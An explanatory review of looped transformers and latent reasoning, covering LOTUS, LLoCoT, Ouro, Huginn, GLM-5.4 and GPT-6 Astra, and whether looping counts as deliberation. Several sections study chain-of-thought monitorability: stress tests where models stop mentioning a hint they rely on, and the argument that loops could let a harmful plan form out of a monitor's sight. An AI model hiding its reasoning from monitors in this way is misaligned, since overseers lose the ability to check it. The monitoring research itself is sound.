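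Coconut still produces its thoughts one at a time, as a model does with written tokens. A looped transformer can instead work on many positions at once. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Ying Fan, Anej Svete and Kangwook Lee do this with a method called LOTUS. They insert 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and run the model over them in six loops. If E stands for the blanks' learned starting vectors and h for their hidden states, each loop computes

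hₜ = f(E + hₜ₋₁)

while attending to the question. The blocks correspond to the steps of a written solution. In training, the model's output layer has to be able to turn each final hidden state into the matching token of that solution, and a second part of the loss rewards the right answer. When the model is in use, it never converts the blanks into text. It writes the answer directly from their hidden states.

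The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K. CODI with SIM-CoT is an earlier method that generates latent thoughts one by one and also learns from written solutions.

| Base model | No reasoning | Written reasoning | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

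As the models grow, the older method falls behind written reasoning, but LOTUS stays within about 1.5 points of it. In the largest model, LOTUS's reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per question, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare calculations, accuracy was still about the same (68.1 and 68.4 per cent), and LOTUS was almost seven times as fast.

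This is some of the best evidence that hidden states can replace a written chain, but the chains were short. Six blocks are enough because 99 per cent of the solutions have at most six steps, and the workspace can't grow for a harder problem. LOTUS also learned from written solutions. When it was trained only on the answers, it scored 63.3 per cent.

The effect of the loop count is harder to interpret. Models trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6, 52.6 and 70.0 per cent, but part of this rise probably reflects how hard it is to train this design with few loops, rather than a benefit from extra steps. The two-loop model scored well below both a model with no reasoning at all (38.3 per cent) and the six-loop model stopped after two loops (40.0 per cent).

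When Fan and colleagues decoded the workspace's final hidden states, the most likely token matched the written solution at 71 per cent of positions. Numbers from a different valid solution, one absent from training, also received more probability than random numbers did. The workspace can therefore hold traces of more than one way to solve a problem, though this doesn't show that the loops compare them. The decoded text is an imperfect guide to the reasoning because the answer depends on the hidden states, not on the tokens researchers extract from them. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, the workspace would count as opaque because it consists of continuous states that training adjusts to suit later steps.

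*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) drops the link between positions and written steps. A separate network first compresses each written solution into 64 vectors that summarise it as a whole. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters then learns to predict these vectors from the question alone, in two loops. It feeds its estimate from the first loop back into the workspace to refine it in the second. Random noise in the final vectors lets the model produce different attempts at the same problem, as sampling does for written reasoning.

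The LLoCoT method averaged 63.6 per cent on four programming tests, compared with 63.2 for written reasoning. But the same model scored 62.7 when trained to answer without reasoning, so these tests leave very little room for either kind of reasoning to help. The written reasoning was also short, at roughly 80 tokens, judging by the number of forward passes. More loops didn't help in a simpler version without the feedback, which scored 62.9 per cent with one loop, 63.2 with three and 61.7 with eight.

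The gain in speed is clearer. LLoCoT began its answer after 0.09 seconds, compared with 3.17 seconds for written reasoning, and finished in 11.5 seconds instead of 15.2. It did about 1.6 times as much arithmetic and used almost twice as much memory, so its speed advantage comes from working on all 64 vectors in parallel. The advantage might be smaller on a machine that serves many users at once and has no idle capacity.

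### When the situation keeps changing

LOTUS and LLoCoT run their loops after the question is complete. In a game or a long conversation, new information keeps arriving, and the model has to update what it has already worked out. Mozer and colleagues argue that this requires recurrence over steps of the text and not only over depth, because with depth alone each update would have to happen in a higher layer than the last, and a long enough text would need more layers than any fixed number of loops could provide.

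Some updates, such as those for parity, can be combined without computing each state in order, and models often learn such shortcuts for texts of limited length. For other updates, recurrence can take at least two forms. A deep layer's output at one step can feed into a shallow layer at the next, as happens with written tokens, Coconut's latent thoughts and, in principle, Huginn's shared slots. A layer can also pass a state directly to the same layer at the next step, and Mozer and colleagues consider improved versions of this design promising. A looped transformer with separate caches has neither kind of recurrence except through the text it writes.

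The drawback is slow training, because the model has to compute arbitrary updates one position at a time. One compromise is to process a block of tokens in parallel and then pass a state to the next block. With blocks of 100 tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens would need 100 sequential steps instead of 10,000, but the state could pass from deep layers to shallow ones only at the end of each block.

Passing a state from token to token does not by itself let a model follow every possible sequence of changes. Mamba passes a state at every token, but its updates are simple enough that a parallel calculation gives the same result. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign it only a moderately greater opaque serial depth than a comparable transformer. A design that could follow any sequence of changes without writing could not be parallelized this way, so its opaque serial depth would have to grow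 with the length of the text. The connection that let it track a changing situation would also let it reason at length without writing the reasoning down. Full-bandwidth transformers, a design from 2026, can pass a continuous state along the text while they write ordinary tokens. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, the readable tokens don't reduce these models' opaque serial depth, because the longest chain of computation can bypass them.

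## Loops and written reasoning in the same model

Looped models that reason well still write long chains of thought. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking wrote about 9,000 tokens per logic puzzle, even though it sends every token through 192 layers. Huginn loses most of its accuracy on GSM8K when it can't write out its steps. So loops have not replaced written reasoning in these models on hard problems. They could still shorten it by doing in one token what used to take several, or they could make each written step more reliable without changing the length.

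Measuring both length and accuracy can, in principle, distinguish these two effects. Suppose an ordinary model writes 1,000 tokens per problem and gets 60 per cent of the problems right. If loops replace some of the written steps, a looped version should reach 60 per cent with fewer tokens. If loops only improve the steps, it should write about as much and be right more often. In practice the effects are hard to separate, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also writes fewer corrections.

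### GLM-5.4: 28 layers, run twice

GLM-5.4 is the largest model whose developer has confirmed that it loops. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched it on 23 November 2026. According to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026), it has about 750 billion parameters, compared with Loopie's 20 billion, and runs 28 layers of the earlier GLM-5 twice. Raschka reports that the closely related GLM-5.2 has 78 layers. If GLM-5.4 also has 78, its effective depth is 78 + 28 = 106 layers, 36 per cent more than without the loop. By comparison, looping doubles the depth of Nanbeige4.2-3B.

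Z.ai converted a finished model into a looped one instead of training one from scratch. According to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), the company said it did this because looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones at equal computation. The Nanbeige team had found that training its looped model from scratch worked better than converting a finished model. These findings are compatible because Z.ai compared looped models with ordinary ones, while Nanbeige compared two ways of making a looped model.

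Two loops would normally need two sets of keys and values, which would take up a lot of memory in a model that accepts a million tokens of text. According to OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다*, both loops in GLM-5.4 share one cache for distant text and keep separate entries only for recent text. The model also uses sparse attention, selecting a small part of the earlier text to attend to, and the second loop reuses the first loop's selection. The shared cache can carry results from the second loop to the first at the next token, as Huginn's shared slots could, only if the second loop writes the shared entries.

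Z.ai tested the conversion on a model with 30 billion parameters. Looping added about 10 per cent to the total training computation, and the score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 19.17 to 30.42 per cent, or from about six correct answers to about nine. The gain is large for so little extra training, but the test is very small. Z.ai also reports clear improvements in scientific reasoning and in tasks with long texts.

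The looped model also wrote less. OhmyNews reports 10 to 15 per cent fewer output tokens, and Inc. Russia reports 10 to 14 per cent fewer reasoning tokens on some of the tests. All these figures come from the company. Both outlets say this is because some of the reasoning moved from the text into the loops.

The arithmetic gives only limited support to that explanation. If every token passes through 36 per cent more layers and an answer has 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens, the model does 16 to 22 per cent more layer steps per answer. These figures assume that the reduction in tokens applies to GLM-5.4 itself and that the model has 78 layers. If the loop had only replaced written steps and left total computation unchanged, the text would have shrunk by about 26 per cent. So most of the added computation did not replace text. Some of it presumably raised the scores, and that improvement could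 explain part of the shortening, since a model that finds the right approach sooner has less to write.

Z.ai admits that GLM-5.4 tends to reason and check its own work at excessive length. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, it took 431 minutes on a test called KingBench 4, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. This shows that a second loop doesn't guarantee a short chain of thought. It isn't evidence that loops lengthen reasoning, because the two models differ in much more than looping. How long a model writes depends heavily on what its training rewarded.

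Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4 performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it had published no full test results for this at launch. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* reports that the company repeated the claim when it opened the model to outside developers on 2 December. Z.ai is now looking at ways to give harder tasks more loops, and it plans to make its next model larger and deeper.

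### Why shorter text is weak evidence

Ordinary models also write less as they improve. Raschka compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and nobody takes this as evidence that Sol has moved its reasoning into loops. He thinks a stronger model gets more right at the first attempt, like a well-prepared student who needs less scrap paper in an exam.

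Training can also shorten the text directly, through a penalty on length that developers can apply to any model. Bryce Little reported in 2026 that such a penalty makes a chain of thought less informative to someone monitoring it.

The effect can depend heavily on training. In an experiment with full-bandwidth transformers, passing a hidden state from token to token shortened a billion-parameter base model's written solutions to MATH500 problems, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Raschka adds that the experiment did not include a conventionally larger model for comparison, which might also have written less.

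To show that reasoning had moved into the loops, researchers would need to train two versions of a model, one looped and one not, on the same data with the same rewards, and compare their text on problems that both solve. They would also have to find, in the looped model's hidden state, the steps missing from its text. Z.ai's comparison comes closer to this than most, but its published averages also include problems that only the looped model solves.

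### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought looping to wide attention in September 2026, although whether the model loops is still uncertain. About two days before the release, the news site *The Information* reported, based on inside information, that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written the next day, *The Information* also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

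Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. Raschka points out that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement just as well. He still considers looping highly likely, partly because of the report and partly because the technique had done well in research, but he thinks better data and training explain more of Astra's success. OpenAI had not confirmed the architecture when he wrote in September, and Wang and colleagues still described it as speculation in October.

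If Astra does loop, Pachocki's statement limits how much. A stack half as deep as GPT-4's could run four times before it reached twice GPT-4's depth. The September post uses this kind of reasoning to guess at three or four loops, far fewer than Huginn's 32. That number would leave Astra's opaque serial depth in the range of ordinary large models.

A factor of two may still matter. The post cites research on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can manage without writing anything down. In that research, models with 1.3 times as many layers could manage tasks twice as long. If this relationship held exactly, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post warns that the experiments had several confounders and that repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, so six is best read as a rough upper figure.

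Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different concern. Pachocki's statement describes the depth at which OpenAI runs the model, and it would still be true if OpenAI had set the number of loops low and could raise it later. Results from open models suggest that raising the number isn't enough. Ouro gets worse beyond the loop counts used in its later training, and Huginn stops improving once its state settles. OpenAI would need to have trained Astra with more loops than it now uses, or to train it further. Greenblatt asked whether a small amount of further training would be enough, and whether the design makes it natural to use many more loops in later models. OpenAI had answered neither question when the post appeared.

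OpenAI's documents show that Astra still writes a chain of thought and that the company relies on it. *Path to Astra*, published in early September, announces additional monitoring of the chain of thought as one of the model's safeguards. The system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that the written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. Accounts of the card differ on the size of the decline. Raschka describes "a bit of regression" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly linked to shorter and less informative text, while Wang and colleagues describe a substantial decrease compared with earlier models.

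Pachocki agrees that the trend is negative but says its causes don't depend on architectural changes. He is an OpenAI executive replying to criticism, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and he promised to explain the causes later. Raschka's comparison of token counts fits Pachocki's claim. Astra doesn't consistently write less than GPT-5.6 Sol across its effort settings, but it needs fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect of a stronger model with or without loops.

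Tests without written reasoning are better evidence of what one forward pass can do. Wang and colleagues cite Rohan Subramani and Neel Nanda, who reported in September that Astra can link several facts and solve complex problems without a chain of thought. Astra can therefore do a good deal of reasoning in its hidden states. But this ability could come from loops, more layers or better training, and outsiders can't tell these apart without access to the weights.

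### Does the text still carry the reasoning?

Researchers can change the number of loops in an open model and keep everything else the same. Wang and colleagues did this with Ouro, running it with four, six and eight loops. They gave the model questions together with a hint and checked whether its chain of thought revealed that it had used the hint. In five of the eight tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account.

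A model may get a question right without needing the hint, so the score has to allow for that. Let a be the share of correct answers without the hint and b the share with it. At least (b − a)/b of the correct answers in the second case must be due to the hint. A second language model, the monitor, reads each chain of thought and flags those that mention the hint and rely on it. If it flags a share m of the correct answers, then

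score = m ÷ ((b − a)/b), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the model is right 40 per cent of the time without the hint and 80 per cent with it. At least half of the correct answers it gives with the hint depend on it. If the monitor flags 30 per cent of all those correct answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent.

The score fell most clearly in stress tests, where the prompt discourages the model from mentioning the hint. The table shows the smaller Ouro model's scores in one of these tests, on the three tasks where they fell.

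| Task | Score, 4 loops | Score, 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 loops | Tokens written, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 7,693 | 8,033 |

The text grew slightly longer while revealing less about where the answer came from, so length alone is a poor measure of how much reasoning a text contains. Across both Ouro models, all eight tasks and both stress tests, changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in the score. Contrary to the general pattern, the larger model's logic answers shrank by 16 per cent between four loops and eight, while accuracy rose from 71 to 79 per cent.

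Wang and colleagues read some of the answers to see what had changed. In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five students with five chapters. With four loops, its reasoning mentioned the user's guess 22 times and worked towards it. With six loops, the model mentioned the guess six times and used it more as a check on its own reasoning. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. Checking the text can't show whether the extra loops let the model work out more for itself, or whether the guess still determined the answer and the text left it out.

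The result is also narrower than the table suggests. On the other five tasks, the score stayed roughly the same. The logic set has only 50 questions, and the comparison uses only those where the hint helped at all three loop counts. More importantly, Ouro's final training used four loops, so six and eight loops exceed what it was trained for. Wang and colleagues argue that the model still reasons well at those counts, because its share of correct answers hardly changes. But in most of these tests the prompt already contains the right answer. On competition problems without hints, Zhu and colleagues found that eight loops roughly halved the larger model's accuracy. The score may have dropped because the model was run beyond its training, not because reasoning moved out of the text. Comparing two loops with four would have avoided this problem, but with two loops the model repeated itself too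 much on some of the harder tasks.

Looped models as a group don't stand out. Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8 per cent in the same stress test, while six unlooped models of similar size, layer count or effective depth ranged from 66.2 to 79.3. Without a stress test, it scored higher than all of them. The models had different training data, so this can't rule out a small effect of looping, but an effect that dominated everything else would have shown up. (Nick Kuhn and colleagues reached a less favourable result in September 2026, reporting that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable in the setting they studied.)

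### Rewarding the loops as well as the answer

The last stage of training partly determines how a looped model divides its work between loops and text. In this stage, reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely. This works for written reasoning because every step is a token, and training can raise or lower a token's probability.

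Loops fit this scheme badly. A 5,000-token solution from a model with four loops involves 20,000 loop outputs, and the checker gives a single mark for all of them. The model also picks each token from the last loop's prediction alone. If h₄ is the hidden state after the fourth loop and g is the output layer, the probability that training adjusts is

P₄ = softmax(g(h₄))

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The error signal can still travel back from the fourth loop to the first, but it only concerns what the earlier loops contributed to P₄. It gives them no separate credit for a good prediction of their own. An exit gate adds a further difficulty. If a token stopped after loop 2 when the model wrote it, a reward applied to loop 4 goes to a prediction that did not produce the token.

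Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, propose RLTT, a training method that rewards the predictions after every loop. The same output layer can turn the state after any loop into probabilities, so obtaining P₁, P₂ and P₃ takes little extra computation. Suppose the four loops gave a token of a correct solution probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Ordinary training tries to raise the 0.7. RLTT also gives the earlier predictions a share of the reward, and they report that this improves reasoning.

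*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving feedback at individual tokens instead of once per written solution. It takes existing text, in this case about 4,400 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and rewards each loop for how well it predicts the next token. Training concentrates on the tokens where the model is most uncertain, because it learns little from easy ones.

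The reward compares the model with a "teacher", which is a slowly updated average of the model's own recent weights. If the teacher would stop at loop k* and gives the true token a probability of p*, the reward for loop k is

R(k) = log pₖ − log p* − λ(k − k*)

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives the true token after loop k, and λ is a penalty for each extra loop. Suppose the teacher stops at loop 3 with a probability of 0.40, and λ is 0.1. If the model reaches 0.50 after loop 2, the reward is 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32. If it reaches 0.52 after loop 4, the reward is 0.26 − 0.10 = 0.16. The slightly better prediction isn't worth two more loops. For difficult tokens, λ is smaller, so that the model has more time.

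Reinforcement learning needs several different attempts to compare, but a looped pass normally goes through the same states every time. Tang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the hidden state and run the same token several times. They train the model to be more likely to stop where the reward was above average. They also train each loop to predict the true token, with more weight on loops where the model is likely to stop and the reward is high.

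On the hardest tokens, the larger Ouro model's accuracy rose from 34.4 to 37.2 per cent, while the average number of loops fell from 3.51 to 2.28. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, when the model always ran all four loops. Its GSM8K score rose from 81.8 to 85.4 per cent. The smaller model's next-token accuracy rose by one point or less at every difficulty level, so the benefit may depend on model size.

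LoopRPT shortens the looping but not the written reasoning. Both methods reward a loop for how well it predicts the next token. When the model works out 2 × 3 + 1, a loop that finds the 6 and keeps it for a later loop gets no direct reward until the prediction of the final 7 improves. If the model writes the 6 down, the 6 is itself the next token, so every loop that helps predict it is rewarded. Models trained this way therefore tend to keep writing down intermediate results and use the loops to get each one right.

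## Whether looping amounts to deliberation

A model that writes "plan B is cheaper but arrives too late" has compared two plans, at least in its text. If it made the same comparison in its loops, there would be no written record, so anyone searching the hidden state would need a more exact idea of what to look for. Aaron Sloman's papers on the architecture of minds provide one.

### What full deliberation requires

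In his 2010 paper, Sloman reserves the term "fully deliberative" for systems that can represent sequences of possible actions, compare them, describe how they differ and choose between them. The options can also be explanations or predictions, but they must have "variable structures", so a system that only ranks the same five responses doesn't qualify. He refers readers to an unpublished working note, *Requirements for a Fully Deliberative Architecture* (2006), for details and a collection of intermediate cases.

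A robot that simulated each of its five possible moves one step ahead and chose the best would fall somewhere between full deliberation and the proto-deliberative systems mentioned earlier, in which the strongest response wins. It would represent outcomes that hadn't happened, but it couldn't combine moves into a plan or save one for later.

Sloman wrote these papers before the transformer existed, and the application of his requirements to looped models that follows is not his.

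A deliberating system has to represent possibilities that its senses and internal signals haven't simply triggered, and keep them separate from its beliefs. For example, someone who wonders whether a bridge is closed shouldn't turn the car round yet. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, suggests that an architecture could hold such contents in an "encapsulated" mode, which blocks their normal uses. Planning, storytelling and counterfactual reasoning all need this.

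Looped models can represent things that are absent from the prompt. To answer two-step questions, the small models of Kohli and colleagues had to find a linking entity that the question didn't name. But the link was a fact they had learned, not a possibility to consider. Encapsulation is harder to find. Huginn would have answered "fish" if stopped at the loops where it favoured "fish" in the starfish question, so the option it was considering was also its current answer. Ouro's training works against encapsulation because it scores the prediction after every loop, so trying out a wrong option in order to reject it would usually raise the loss. The state could still hold the option in a form that the output layer ignores, but the studies described earlier don't show this.

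Written reasoning can use ordinary words such as "suppose" to consider an idea without asserting it. Developers also separate a model's reasoning from its reply. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that they do this because users don't want to read hundreds of pages of intermediate results and because training benefits from a distinction between pondering and answering.

Sloman also requires that the system be able to build its options from parts. The options must have what linguists call compositional semantics, in which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. For example, "wash the cup, then fill it" and "fill the cup, then wash it" have the same parts but describe different plans. He notes in the same 2004 paper that all organisms use information in the form of numbers or lists of numbers, but only some can also handle structures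 of varying depth, such as plans.

Being a list of numbers doesn't make a hidden state simple, since a computer also stores every written plan as a list of numbers. In the pointer example, the hidden states at 17 positions together held a map that the loops could recombine. The best evidence from trained models comes from Kohli and colleagues, whose looped model combined facts it had never had to combine in training. However, the questions in these tests specified which facts to combine and in what order, which a planner has to work out for itself.

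Comparing options requires representing how they differ as well as finding out which is stronger. A traveller deliberating between a cheaper train and one that arrives before a talk begins keeps both differences in mind, because the choice depends on how much each matters that day. No study of looped models has yet shown this kind of comparison in the hidden state. Huginn's reversals are consistent with it, but they could also occur if one option's score simply rose more slowly than another's. The workspace of LOTUS held traces of a second valid solution alongside the one it had learned, which shows at most that two options can be present together.

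Fully deliberative systems may also store what they have worked out for later use. Sloman distinguishes transient information, which is gone once the system has made its selection, from enduring records, which the system needs to compare what happened at different times. Within one token, a looped model has only transient information. With separate caches, loop 10 can't look up the state at loop 3, so an idea from loop 3 survives only if every loop in between has carried it along. This can fail, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model sometimes lost a correct Sudoku solution as it looped.

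Finally, something has to control the process. A planning program must at least detect whether it has reached its goal and, if not, select what to try next. Sloman assigns anything more ambitious to a separate layer, which he calls metamanagement, a term from Luc Beaudoin's 1994 work. A system with metamanagement monitors its own processing and intervenes in it, for example by slowing a process down, abandoning it, changing its priority or shifting attention elsewhere. To detect that it has come no closer to solving a problem, it needs to condense many small events into a summary it can store and consult again.

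Ouro's exit gate only controls when to stop. It can't send the computation back to an earlier candidate, and it has no summary of how the last few loops went. In the rare cases where Huginn's state falls into an orbit, nothing in the model is designed to detect this and try another approach. Sloman uses the term "trivial introspection" for such simple self-checks, and points out that even a program comparing the values in two registers could be said to introspect in this sense.

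### Loops as extra layers

The simplest answer is that a looped pass is an ordinary pass with more layers. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model in which the second and third layers run three times, so the hidden state passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. Unrolling the loop gives a model with eight separate layers, in which the second, fourth and sixth have the same weights, as do the third, fifth and seventh. The two models compute the same thing at every step and differ only in how much storage they take. If an ordinary eight-layer pass is a reaction rather than deliberation, the looped pass must be too.

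Alexander draws the comparison to assess a risk. Suppose devising a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model that can run only 100 layers before it writes has to put some of the plan into its text, where a monitor might see it. Looping the 100 layers ten times would remove that safeguard, but so would building a model with 1,000 layers. Pachocki's defence of Astra depends on the same equivalence between looping and adding layers. He cites the depth of the computation and leaves open whether the model loops. Raschka also relies on the equivalence when he remarks that a larger model would need fewer written steps, just as a looped one might.

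Experiments with trained models give the argument some support. Saunshi and colleagues pushed the layers of an ordinary, unlooped model towards having the same weights, and it gained much of the advantage that looped models had shown in mathematics and simple reasoning.

A looped model with a learned halting rule can still be unrolled into a fixed-depth network if it has a maximum number of loops, even though different inputs need different depths. Ouro, for example, never runs more than four loops, so one can lay out all four in a row, compute everything and let the halting gate pick which result to use, as its original code did. A loop without a maximum can't be unrolled this way. The theory suggests that this could matter, since a loop count that grows with the input can solve problems that theorists believe are beyond any fixed depth. Huginn's convergence test could in principle let it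 run indefinitely, but in practice its state settles after a few dozen loops and further ones add nothing, so the lack of a maximum makes little difference in existing models.

A better objection is that the unrolling argument would rule out deliberation in any process with a fixed limit on its length. A chess program that searches for at most a minute performs a limited number of operations on a board of fixed size, so one could write them all out as a fixed, enormous circuit. The same is true of a language model that may write at most 5,000 tokens, if the random numbers used for sampling count as part of its input. If having an unrolled equivalent made a process reactive, the chess program and the written chain of thought would be reactive too.

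So the argument shows that a looped model and its unrolled version either both deliberate or both merely react, but it doesn't show which. Concluding that both merely react requires a further premise, that no pass through a stack of layers can represent and compare possibilities. The older usage that counts feed-forward networks as reactive doesn't establish this for modern language models.

In his 2004 paper, Sloman also warns against judging by outputs, noting that a system trained without any deliberative mechanism can imitate the behaviour of one that has it, though it would need far more storage to cover the many special cases. A giant lookup table could give the same answers as a planner without planning. Exact unrolling, however, preserves every intermediate state as well as the answer. The corresponding layers of the unrolled model compare two candidates if and only if loop 3 of the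 looped model does. Researchers would have to look at the states to find out whether that comparison takes place.

Unrolling a looped network hides the fact that every step uses the same weights. The unrolled layers are identical, but nothing requires them to be, so a programmer could change one without changing the others. The looped network has to use a single block for every step, which favours general procedures over special cases. This may be why the looped model of Kohli and colleagues could combine facts in new ways. Reusing one block is also economical, as Sloman expects deliberative systems to be, though a reactive mechanism can be economical too.

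The view that loops only deepen a reaction would be hard to defend if an experiment showed that a pass builds candidates and rejects one because of a specific fault. That result would also imply that some ordinary deep models can deliberate in a single pass. Describing a looped model as a fixed stack would also be misleading if the model kept solving longer problems as its loops increased far beyond the counts used in training.

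### Iteration as thought

Alexander compares adding loops to giving the same mathematician more time, and adding real layers to hiring one with more knowledge and training. A mathematician who returns to a problem for years is clearly deliberating, so the comparison shows why many people find it natural to call looping thinking. But it is about how much each change improves a model, so it isn't evidence about what happens in the loops.

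There are good reasons to call looping deliberation. Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn as reasoning in latent space, and the model makes use of more loops when the prompt contains more worked examples. In Cui and Ye's multiple-choice tests, it often switched away from an answer it had ranked highest early on, and it took longer when the wrong options were plausible. If a person behaved like this, we would say they were making up their mind. Each step on its own is reactive, but that doesn't count against calling the whole process deliberation, just as it doesn't for written reasoning.

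Another argument for calling looping deliberation is that it can sometimes replace written reasoning. LOTUS solves school mathematics problems almost as well as a model that writes out its reasoning, and its hidden workspace was trained to correspond to the written steps. If the written steps count as deliberation, it would be odd to say the hidden ones don't just because they aren't written out. The theorem by Saunshi and colleagues supports this argument, because the written reasoning that loops can imitate includes comparisons between plans.

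But hesitation is easy to produce without weighing plans. For example, two responses might compete in a proto-deliberative mechanism. The stronger one's lead grows by half at every loop, and the mechanism acts when the lead reaches 1.

- With an initial lead of 0.5, the lead is 0.75 after one loop and 1.125 after two, so the choice takes two loops.
- With an initial lead of 0.05, it is still only 0.85 after seven loops and reaches 1.28 after eight.

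The closer pair takes four times as long. An observer would see a quick decision in the easy case and a slow one in the hard case, although the mechanism represents only the strength of each option. Multiple-choice tests are close to this arrangement, because the prompt supplies four candidate answers and the model has to choose one.

A process can also improve a guess repeatedly without considering alternatives. Gradient descent, to which Geiping and colleagues compare Huginn's loop, can take a long time, follow a curved path and end far from where it began, but in its basic form it keeps only one guess at a time. If the analogy is accurate, it is evidence against the loops deliberating in Sloman's sense.

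The argument from replacement depends on whether the replaced text contains deliberation. LOTUS learned from written solutions that are mostly short calculations. Doing these calculations internally is multi-step reasoning, but it needn't involve choosing between options. The evidence for deliberation would be much stronger if LOTUS did equally well on problems whose written solutions set out two approaches and abandon one.

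Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to doubt that looped models would learn to weigh options by themselves. Models learn to reason in text partly from human reasoning that includes phrases like "wait, what if", which Alexander mentions to explain why developers don't simply loop a model until it has the answer. There is no comparable collection of hidden states recorded from people changing their minds. Training would have to either reward correct final answers and let the model find a method, or translate written examples into hidden states, as LOTUS does.

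A few experiments could refute this view, at least for Huginn. Researchers could run the test suggested earlier, suppressing the early leading answer in the hidden state to see whether the final answer still rises at the same point. They could also use questions that don't list the answers, to see whether the reversals disappear. Evidence for the view would have to link the rejection of an answer to a reason. Suppose a model rejects a travel plan because the last train leaves at nine. If researchers erased only the train time from the state and the model then kept the plan, it would be fair to say that the model had evaluated the plan.

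### Whether deliberation needs words

Some philosophers would rule out part of this because they think certain kinds of thought require language. José Luis Bermúdez defends a careful version of that view in *Thinking Without Words* (2003). He thinks animals and infants can have beliefs, choose an action for the sake of its result and make simple inferences, such as concluding from the presence of lions that the gazelles have left the waterhole. But he thinks they can't reflect on their own thoughts.

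Bermúdez argues, roughly, that to ask whether one of my beliefs is well supported, I have to think about the belief itself in a form that shows its structure, because the structure determines what would support the belief and what follows from it. A mental picture doesn't show this structure. A picture of a lion at the waterhole fits both the belief that a lion is there and the belief that something dangerous is there, though different evidence supports each. If the brain has an internal code built like sentences, that code would show the structure, but the thinker has no access to it. Sentences of a public language show the structure and are accessible, whether spoken aloud or silently, so he concludes that reflecting on thoughts depends on language.

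Bermúdez's book is not about language models, but applied to them, his view would suggest that a model could choose between actions and perhaps even make simple plans by looping, and would have to write to check its own reasoning. Huginn loses most of its accuracy on GSM8K when it can't write out its steps. This shows that it needs text to get through calculations with several steps, which is mostly what these problems require, but it is little evidence about whether a model needs text to reflect.

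In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review evidence that people can reason without language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can barely produce or understand a sentence, yet they can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, play chess and work out what caused something. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to language also show little activity during many such tasks.

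Most of these abilities are consistent with Bermúdez's view, since he never claimed that all reasoning needs words. Formal logic is harder for him to explain, as is the finding that some of these people can still infer what someone else believes, which involves thinking about a thought. He could reply that predicting where a man will look for his keys may be less demanding than judging whether the man's belief about where he left them was justified. He could also reply that most of the patients had used language for decades before their injury, so language may have built abilities that later worked without it. The studies of aphasia are therefore strong evidence that people don't need words at the moment of reasoning, but weaker evidence that they could have learned to reason that way without language.

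The difference matters less for a language model, which has already learned from trillions of words. A model that deliberated in its loops would still be using language, even though it wrote nothing. Its hidden states could have the structure of sentences, and in LOTUS most of the states decode into the matching tokens of a written solution. Access is not an obstacle either, since each loop receives the whole state produced by the previous one. So even if Bermúdez is right about people, a looped model might satisfy his conditions without writing.

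People with aphasia show that reasoning without words is possible, but their example doesn't show that looped models deliberate. The brain areas these people rely on to reason developed through perception and action as well as talk, and a language model has nothing obviously equivalent.

Sloman calls the ability to represent things that themselves represent something, including one's own earlier thoughts, "meta-semantic competence". For example, someone whose neighbour believes there are fairies in his garden can describe that belief, and predict what the neighbour will do about it, without sharing it. Sloman proposes to support this competence with the same encapsulation that planning needs, which is a feature of the architecture, and he doesn't make it depend on a public language.

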